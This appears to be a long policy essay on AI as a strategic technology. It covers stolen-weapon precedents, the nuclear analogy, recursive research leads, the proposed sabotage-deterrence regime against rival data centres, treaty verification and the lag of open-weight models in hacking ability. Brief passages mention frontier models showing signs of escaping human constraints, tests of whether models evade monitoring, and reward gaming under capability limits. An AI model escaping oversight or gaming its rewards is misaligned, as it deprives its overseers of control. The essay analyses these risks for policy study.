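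EternalBlue is the best precedent for a stolen weapon in the form of a file. It exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. By most accounts, the NSA wrote it and used it for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and how the group obtained it has never become public. In May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June, another program, NotPetya, spread using EternalBlue and other tools. The two governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion.

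Two hostile states had thus used what was by most accounts an American weapon within three months of its publication, without any training in how the NSA worked. The Shadow Brokers had only a copy, so American spies could in principle have kept using the original. A spy agency can also reveal an exploit by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the leak, possibly after catching them in an attack on the group's own computers. Exploits could therefore be copied, stolen unnoticed and exposed through use before AI models raised the same problems.

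Microsoft had released a patch against EternalBlue a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and every computer that installed the patch was permanently safe from EternalBlue. Many owners hadn't installed it, which is why the damage was so great, but the exploit could only lose value from then on. If the Shadow Brokers had published a model as good as the people who wrote EternalBlue, one patch would have helped much less, because attackers could have used the model to find the next flaw. Defenders could have used the same model to look for it too.

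Before AI, biological weapons could already be copied cheaply from a stolen sample. A vial of anthrax is both a weapon and the means of growing more, and anyone who takes a few drops from a flask leaves the owner with nearly all of it. The FBI traced the anthrax in the letters of 2001 to a flask at an American army laboratory, although a panel of scientists later found the laboratory evidence less conclusive than the FBI did. Unlike anthrax, which produces only more anthrax, a model can help people develop something that neither they nor its maker had before.

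### The case against the nuclear analogy

The heads of the leading AI companies like to compare AI with nuclear technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency when people ask how to regulate AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give three reasons why governments should use a different framework. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, had earlier compared AI with the combustion engine.

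One reason is that AI has uses in nearly every industry, while nuclear technology's most important use in world politics is the bomb, and reactors supply less than a tenth of the world's energy. Withholding AI would therefore give up far more benefits than withholding plutonium. Horowitz and Kahn add that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to build terrible weapons, and that nobody regulates doctorates like weapons.

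Horowitz and Kahn are right about the cost, but wide civilian use doesn't make control impossible. Most aircraft engines power airliners, and governments still license the export of the sensitive ones. The comparison with doctorates is weaker, because a physicist takes years to train and can then refuse to work on a weapon or leave the country, while a state that holds a model's weights can run a thousand copies within a day and retrain any that refuse. Horowitz and Kahn also wrote that AI is not a weapon at all. That claim was already becoming hard to defend for computer break-ins a few months later, when Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign.

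They also argue that AI has no input that suppliers can reliably withhold. Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear regime essentially an export cartel, which works because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. The closest equivalent for AI is chips. Most advanced chips come from a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers get chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs. On this view, export controls on chips only delay a rival's progress.

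Nuclear materials are a little less special than this argument implies. Many countries have uranium ore and about a dozen have learned to enrich it, but only ASML makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. In that respect, a cartel could withhold chips more easily than enriched uranium. There are two better reasons to doubt the comparison. A bomb uses up its plutonium, while a smuggled chip can run one model after another for years. And withholding chips from someone who wants to train a model doesn't keep them from getting weights that others have published. According to Hatz, even Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, concede that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

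The last reason is that AI's effect is a matter of degree. A state either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even one old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. How much a state gains from AI, as from engines or electricity, depends on how well the technology performs. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be an exception because it could give its first owner a lasting advantage.

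Horowitz and Kahn are right, on the whole, that AI's strategic effects are gradual, which is a serious problem for any plan that treats "having AI" as a line that states either cross or don't. Some results from 2026 look less gradual than they expected. In AISI's hardest test, OpenAI's models went straight from no successes to success in every completed run. A method for breaking a cipher may likewise be useless until it suddenly works on the version that banks use. But a country has thousands of networks, some much harder to break into than others, so a series of sudden successes adds up to a fairly gradual change. AI models also become outdated faster than bombs. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, while GPT-4, which was remarkable in 2023, would not worry a security team today.

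Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda think the nuclear analogy gives the nuclear order too much credit. In a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the news site Minval carried in Russian, they recall President Kennedy's 1963 forecast that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Nine have them today, but treaties and inspectors explain only part of that. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop, Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, and Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted it badly enough and got it. If this regime has struggled to control material that inspectors can weigh, controlling AI should be harder still. LaRoche and Panda add that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action.

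### What the analogy is still good for

The best-known recent application of nuclear strategy to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. It proposes that the United States use AI to become more competitive, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and use the threat of sabotage to deter rivals from seeking dominance. To stop AI from spreading, it recommends securing chips and model weights and building in technical protections against misuse.

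Their case rests on the size of the possible harm. States have managed nuclear weapons for longer than any other technology that puts everyone at risk, so it would be odd to ignore that experience just because AI is software. Their plan to stop AI's spread also survives some of the objections, since it can work even if AI has many uses and its effects arrive gradually. But it requires somebody to be able to withhold the dangerous part, which is possible for a closed model with good security but not for one that anyone can already download.

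Hatz offers a more modest defence of the nuclear comparison. Most of the works in the 2025 review concede that AI is digital, fast-moving and mostly private, but still use the nuclear case. Some borrow its vocabulary, such as deterrence and stability, to describe more exactly how AI differs. Others look for mistakes to avoid. The Soviet Union, for example, rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the reviewed studies concludes that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. In his study of the Manhattan Project, also in the review, Toby Ord uses the example of the Soviet spies to argue that even a developer as well guarded as Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to leak. It therefore shouldn't assume that rivals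 are far behind and plan to do its safety research in the last months before a breakthrough.

Other writers use the early nuclear years to show that statesmen once took ambitious ideas seriously. Before the Cold War hardened, American officials were willing to discuss giving up their monopoly on the atomic bomb.

If the nuclear analogy is defended as useful both where AI resembles nuclear weapons and where it differs, then no fact about AI could count against it. Aviation, cyberspace and the law of the sea could also be useful for contrast. Klyman and Piliero, for instance, recommend agreements that restrain behaviour when states can't keep a technology from spreading. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between Washington and Moscow set rules for how warships behave near each other without limiting how many either side could build. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal commercial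 secrets through hacking. That is an even closer precedent for AI, but not an encouraging one, because by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

Hatz and the critics disagree less than their titles suggest. Horowitz and Kahn object to copying nuclear institutions, while Hatz mostly defends learning from nuclear history. The remaining dispute is over chips, where people such as Hendrycks want to copy an actual nuclear policy.

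### What is new

The thefts by Fuchs and the Shadow Brokers show that some of AI's strategic properties are not new. Rivals have copied strategic secrets before while the owners kept the originals and noticed nothing, and a stolen file has caused billions of dollars in damage. Earlier strategic technologies such as engines were also privately owned and used mostly by civilians. AI has these properties to a greater degree. A model is more valuable than any exploit, more people use it than ever used a reactor, and every answer it gives reveals something about its abilities.

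A thief who copies a frontier model gets a working copy of the skill that makes further weapons, which seems new. Fuchs passed on knowledge that other people had to turn into a bomb, and the centrifuge parts in Libya stayed in their crates because the country lacked people who could use them. The nearest precedent is probably the fuzzer, a program that feeds random or altered input into other software until something breaks. Anyone can copy a fuzzer, and fuzzers have found thousands of flaws, but skilled people had to decide what to test, work out which failures mattered, and write the exploit. Frontier models can now do much of that work.

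An AI model is a single file that can serve as a weapon, help make other weapons and be stolen. This combination is new, but it applies fully only to hacking and codebreaking, where the product is also a file. A state that wants a missile or a virus still has to build or grow it. For that purpose, a stolen model resembles the atomic bomb papers that Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union, with the important difference that the state can ask the model questions.

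## Rivalry between the leading states

Theft narrows the gap between two states' models, but the gap can widen if the leader's models do AI research. A better model helps build its successor sooner, and that successor then helps build the next one. A rival's fear depends largely on how big the lead could get.

### How a lead can feed itself

AI researchers repeatedly decide what to try, write the code, run the experiment on their company's chips and draw a conclusion. Models already do much of the coding. If they also choose good experiments and interpret the results well, the speed of research will no longer be limited by how fast people work.

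Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the extreme case an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that runs without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a model that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They point out that even a tenfold speed-up, far less than the product of those two numbers, would fit a decade of progress into a year. Such caution makes sense because the copies would have to share the same chips, and because ideas get harder to find. If each generation of models makes research 50 per cent faster, but the next improvement takes 50 per cent more work, progress continues at its old pace.

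A toy example shows how a speed-up affects a lead. It measures progress in unaided months, each equal to what a developer would achieve in a month without help from AI. The leader starts six months ahead, and its models then double its speed for a year. The follower gets no such help, but it may be able to copy whatever the leader had six months earlier.

| Time passed | Leader | Follower without copying | Lead | Follower with copying | Lead |
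|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 months | 18 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 months | 30 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 12 |

Without copying, the lead grows from 6 to 18. With copying it stops at 12, because six months before the end of the year the leader had reached 18, and the follower now has that too. Once copying beats the follower's own research,

lead = leader's speed × copying delay

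At four times the normal speed, the same six-month delay would equal 24 months of unaided progress. Copying therefore limits the leader's advantage in time but not in capability, so a follower could stay six months behind for years while its models fell further short of the leader's.

The leader can lengthen the delay by keeping new models in-house, where nobody else can collect their answers. If it holds each model back for four months, the delay becomes ten months and the lead at double speed becomes 20 months. But the example leaves out that the follower can use the models it copies to speed up its own research.

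ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, about twice the current gap, if they could not follow them so closely. Distillation is only part of the benefit of following, because followers also read about promising techniques and avoid spending compute on ideas that failed elsewhere.

### How fast models speed up research

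The doubling of speed in the example is an assumption. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some of the best public evidence on whether it is realistic. The study separated research judgment from programming. In each of eight problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, the model under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second model, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran it on one H100, an AI chip. Twenty-four human experts also worked under the same rules, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

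They measured how much computing each side needed for the same result:

compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours / model's chip-hours

A multiplier of 2 means that the model got as far in 20 hours as the expert did in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

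This does not mean that a company using Opus 5.5 does research 2.3 times as fast. If experiments take up half of a project's time and nothing else changes, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 2.3) ≈ 1.4

TasteVal also found that the quality of the models' final results, after they had used their whole computing budget, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. Models have become much quicker at reaching the experts' level, but they haven't sped up nearly as much at going beyond it. The slower trend may matter more in a race between states, because a leader pulls ahead of its rivals by making discoveries they haven't made.

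Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. But the human experts' submissions had none either, so this may reflect what anyone can do with 40 hours on one chip. The problems' clear scoring is a better reason for caution, because real research often lacks a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four problems, an earlier model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

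TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, and models seem weaker at that. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for random guessing. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

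The most useful evidence is inside the companies. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic and reported what it learned in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might speed up other developers. Researchers at both organisations had that evidence and were still quite unsure what it meant.

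Models are probably speeding up the leaders' research, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they have doubled its speed. The three-month trend in TasteVal is less than a year old. Unless it has very good spies, a foreign government trying to judge how fast Anthropic is moving has less evidence than METR had.

### Whether the frontier or adoption decides

The importance of a 12- or 18-month lead depends on what a state can do with it. On the frontier view, whoever has the best models wins, because those models will invent decisive weapons before anyone else can respond. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of success. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon but would still have to fear its nuclear missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear those missiles, perhaps because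 it had learned to locate every missile submarine.

Armed forces would struggle to adapt to a discovery like that. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the Columbia-class submarine. The United States formally began building the first one in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Its nuclear strategy depends on nobody learning how to find these submarines for decades, which is risky if AI speeds up science.

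Jeffrey Ding, co-author of the formula for strategic assets, thinks that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. He bases this on earlier industrial revolutions in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led the world in chemicals around 1900, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding thinks this happened because America trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools into one industry after another. Japan later took the lead in consumer electronics but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread through more of the economy. If AI follows this pattern, a country with year-old models in every factory and ministry will beat one that has the newest model in a few laboratories.

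Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that accidents, misuse and disruption reduce a country's gains from AI. A country that recovers well from failures might end up ahead of one that invents faster.

Events in 2026 give some support to both views. American forces had frontier models in the war with Iran and struck thousands of targets, yet Iran was still attacking ships months later. That fits Ding's view that having the technology is not enough. Unreleased models also discovered weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and the many people using older models are not known to have found them. That better fits the frontier view, although two companies made such discoveries within months of each other.

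Better evidence would come from comparing users. If Ding is right, productivity and military performance should depend mainly on how thoroughly organisations have rebuilt their work around AI. Two organisations that have done this equally well should perform about the same, even if one has a newer model, and a country with the second-best models but better adoption should catch up. If the frontier view is right, the leader's in-house models should increasingly achieve things that rivals can't reproduce with older models, even when they know those things are possible. The lead in unaided months should also keep growing despite copying.

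In Ding's historical cases, adoption took decades because people had to install the machine tools, retrain the workers and redesign the factories. AI agents can do some of the equivalent work themselves, so adoption may be much faster this time. And if an intelligence recursion squeezed a decade of research into one year, the year would be over before most companies had changed anything. Ding's argument is therefore strongest if AI research speeds up only moderately, which is what the evidence currently suggests.

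### The security dilemma

Governments have to plan before anyone settles this debate. They face what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another feel less safe, so both arm even if neither wants a fight. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. It is still unclear whether AI favours attack, but the second condition clearly holds.

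From the outside, a data centre that serves paying customers looks the same as one that trains a military model, and it may well be doing both. Claude helps programmers, and it also ranked targets in Iran. Chinese officials would be foolish to treat Anthropic as just another software company, and American officials have the same reason to worry about Alibaba. Even a company with no military plans can't offer much reassurance, because its government could put the finished model to military use without changing any chips.

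A simple calculation shows how dangerous this is. Suppose that an attack on a rival's AI programme would certainly work, and that a government compares it with waiting. It has reason to attack if

probability of being dominated × cost of being dominated > cost of attacking

If a state thinks domination by a rival would be 20 times as bad as the war that an attack might start, it has reason to attack once it puts the chance of domination at just over 5 per cent. Wide belief in the frontier view therefore makes an attack more likely, whether or not the view is true. Leaders who agree with Ding would think a rival's breakthrough much less harmful, and could wait for better intelligence.

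Fear of disaster might be expected to hold both sides back, as it did in the Cold War. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that it won't. In a nuclear stand-off, striking first makes sense only if victory is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from war if it doesn't, and I is the loss from making the attempt. Take I = 1 and D = 100. If the strike has an even chance of success, victory has to be worth 102 to justify the attempt. If the chance is only one in ten, it has to be worth 910. So very destructive weapons that are likely to survive a first strike make restraint attractive.

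In the model, the winner of the AI race dominates everyone completely, so nobody can retaliate. If the leader loses control of its AI, the follower suffers just as badly, so a state that holds back is still exposed to the disaster it is trying to avoid. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of complete domination. If the loser kept its nuclear missiles and most of its economy, holding back would be much more attractive.

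### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to turn this fear into a source of stability. They reason that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival controls it. If the rival controls it, the rival can dominate everybody, and if the rival doesn't, nobody is safe. States have little reason to trust a rival's promise to use it peacefully, because the rival could break that promise once it had won. States will therefore try to stop such a project before it succeeds.

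Hendrycks and colleagues think that states can sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Frontier training needs enormous sites full of chips, which can't be hidden or defended against a hypersonic missile. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and saboteurs could still attack them during construction. Every government should therefore be able to see that its own bid for dominance would fail, and be deterred from making one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

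The attacks could escalate gradually. Spies would start by reading a developer's messages. Hackers might then secretly sabotage a training run or make chips fail more often, which is easy to overlook because training runs go wrong anyway. If this failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. The most severe step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

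To keep a small attack from starting a large war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other in advance which acts would bring which response. They also want data centres built far from cities and left unfortified. Inspections would let a rival spare the data centres that only serve customers.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that MAIM works by preventing a project from succeeding, while nuclear deterrence works by threatening revenge. It compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison has aged badly, because five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Whatever else caused that war, a state that relies on sabotage can't count on keeping the conflict limited.

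### Objections and replies

**Visibility.** Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can count a rival's chips but can't observe its research ideas. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers had found cheaper methods rather than building an unusually large data centre. A government could miss a similar breakthrough, or it could panic over a harmless project, for example if China bought chips for a national cloud service and Washington thought they were for superintelligence. Arnold adds that a state afraid of sabotage has a strong incentive to spread false information about its progress.

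Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least includes inspections. They are right that MAIM didn't create the fear, but mistakes become more dangerous if governments openly prepare to attack on suspicion. Nobody has yet built the inspection system that is supposed to prevent such mistakes.

**Thresholds.** A threat works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as the trigger. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it lasting months or years. They also argue that a vague threshold can work, since American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that limit.

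The power grid example is less helpful than it seems, because everybody notices when a grid fails, but nothing alerts anyone when the share of research done by AI rises from 80 to 90 per cent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. These figures could make a threshold more definite if foreign governments believed them.

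In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. A government whose data centre had just been destroyed would be unlikely to see the attack as self-defence, especially if the centre had been training a commercial model.

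Iran has already targeted data centres with drones, as Clancy and Naugle (2026) note in *AI Sovereignty*. They also treat a rival's electricity, water, data and skilled workers as possible targets, and most of these are much closer to civilian life than a remote data centre.

Abecassis and Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its programme loses it just as it would through sabotage, so it may lose little by going ahead. A developer can also recover from an attack if its researchers survive and it keeps copies of its weights elsewhere. Replacing chips and power could take a long time, but the developer wouldn't have to relearn everything.

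Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would slow even a state determined to race. It would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose less alarming research methods to avoid attack. If it insisted on fortifying its data centres and refusing all talks, rivals would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will gain a few years in which states can build something better, a claim that is more modest, and more believable, than the one the name suggests.

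Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise another objection to the plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They doubt that either country could get a decisive advantage while the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a few months into an overwhelming lead. The toy example shows that this would happen only if the leader's speed rose a great deal and the follower couldn't copy the results quickly.

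Some researchers at RAND would rather reduce the damage that a rival's success could do. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make America's AI industry more resilient, so that neither side expects to gain much from attacking or getting ahead.

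This contradicts the advice to leave data centres unfortified, but both positions have Cold War precedents. The 1972 treaty on missile defence kept cities vulnerable so that neither superpower could expect to survive a nuclear war it had started. Each superpower also hid missiles in submarines so that the missiles would survive an attack. A fortified data centre might protect a country's ability to recover or an attempt at dominance, and a rival would again have to guess which.

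A state can start building resilience without anyone else's consent, by repairing software, storing spare parts and preparing hospitals for outages. This is good policy if the first state to reach superintelligence gets a large but survivable advantage, but it would not protect other states if the advantage were total, as the frontier view holds.

### Why agreements are hard to check

The obvious alternative to threats is a treaty. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies are much harder to limit than others. They look at how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy have integrated the technology.

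If a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart, states can often check an agreement from a distance. A satellite can photograph missile silos without revealing much else about the country. If the uses are hard to tell apart but the technology is confined to a few places, inspectors can visit those places, as they do with uranium enrichment plants. Agreement is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors would have to look closely at much of a country's industry and armed forces and would learn a lot that had nothing to do with the treaty.

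AI models are a very hard case for arms control. The same weights can plan deliveries or break into networks, and banks, hospitals and armies all use them. To find out whether a developer is running an intelligence recursion, an inspector would need to know what its AI agents are working on, which experiments they have run and how the training code works. A rival would want to steal this same knowledge. Arnold similarly argues that a spy who can see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also see how it got there.

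METR's visit to Anthropic shows the problem on a small scale. METR did not want to build a competing model and had the company's consent, yet Anthropic still withheld much of the evidence from the public. Anthropic seems very unlikely to show the same evidence to a team from Beijing, or Alibaba to show its own to a team from Washington.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI system as the inspector. It would examine the code and commands inside the building and report only whether the developer was keeping to the agreement. The host could erase the AI after each visit, whereas a human inspector would remember any secrets they saw. Both governments would first need to be confident that the inspector had no hidden loyalties and that the host was showing it the real system. Hendrycks and colleagues admit the idea is still speculative.

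### The proposals of late 2026

American companies have begun to discuss limits on their own models. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published a proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and to raise the limit as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that they want to start with whether a model does what people intend and whether people can monitor it. OpenAI also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security.

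A limit on intelligence requires a way to measure it. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next, then

loss = −average of ln p

perplexity = e^loss

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own perplexity figures. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as admitting that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

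Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but doubted that it would work as a limit. Loss leaves out what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. His comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, shows how much this omission matters. The capability score combines results from many tests.

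| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. Limiting training compute might not work much better. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer.

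According to IT之家, Kaplan also warned that companies would learn to game the number, and that they would rely more on reinforcement learning to get round the limit. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in ways its developers never wanted, so the limit might make models less safe. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, external auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build the next. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to write into a treaty.

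Anthropic has started to impose such a delay on itself. It says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days from every leading developer. Anthropic also postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The company also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. Chinese officials have little reason to rely on an American company's pause if Americans themselves can't verify it.

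ChinaTalk finds it less likely than many people think that slowing down would let China take the lead, which is the usual objection to it. If the United States restricted its developers' compute or their use of AI in research, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, because Chinese developers would have less to follow. In the toy example, when the leader returns from double to normal speed, its lead over a follower that copies it shrinks from 12 months of unaided progress to six. To overtake the leader, the follower needs progress of its own. How long a one-sided slowdown remains safe therefore depends on how good Chinese research is without American models to learn from, which is hard to know in advance.

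Some people in Beijing appear to share the worry. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, carried an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject he had seen in such an authoritative publication. The essay does not bind China's government or its companies, and officials who fear losing control of AI may also fear losing the race. But the two governments could warn each other about models that escape control, and this would not require either to let inspectors into its data centres.

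## How capability spreads to other states and groups

A state or a criminal gang can get a dangerous capability without stealing it. A developer may publish a model's weights, another developer may reach the same capability through its own research, or the capability may become so cheap that almost anyone can afford it. Better security at Anthropic or OpenAI would do little to prevent any of this.

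### Release, rediscovery and falling cost

Open release is the quickest way for capability to spread. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. From that day, a health ministry and a ransomware gang could download the same file, and Moonshot could not switch off either copy afterwards.

Rediscovery is harder to prevent because a second developer can reach the same capability without taking anything from the first. AISI reported in April that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack. By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed it, and so had China's Kimi K3. American rivals don't share their weights with each other, so most of this spread probably came from separate research along similar lines. The source of the Chinese models' capability is less clear because their developers had also collected Claude's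 answers.

Falling costs give people with less money access to existing abilities. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, performance like GPT-4's cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now, a 50-fold drop that amounts to the price halving roughly every six and a half months. The models are also shrinking. Willison (2026) noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored one point below Zhipu's 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 on a general index. GLM-5.2 had come out two months earlier. Stored at half a byte per parameter, the smaller model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. However, nearly equal scores on a general index don't guarantee equal skill at hacking.

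### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

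A lag in days can misrepresent the difference in ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leading closed model, Fable 5.2, by 31 points and 93 days. Ergo scored only 14 points below Kimi, but its lag was 84 days longer. Closed models improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can add months to the lag.

Hacking ability has to be measured separately from general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers the gap in both, and Barry reports Epoch's latest hacking result in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared GLM-5.2 with earlier American models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers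 say* gives CAISI's estimate for the next version, GLM-5.3.

| Source and month (2026) | Ability | Open model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best available, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
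| CAISI, September, in The Straits Times | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 4 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI and Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 different tasks, so their estimates of its lag differ by two or three months. Anyone planning defences should probably assume the shorter lag. Epoch AI's hacking figure also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

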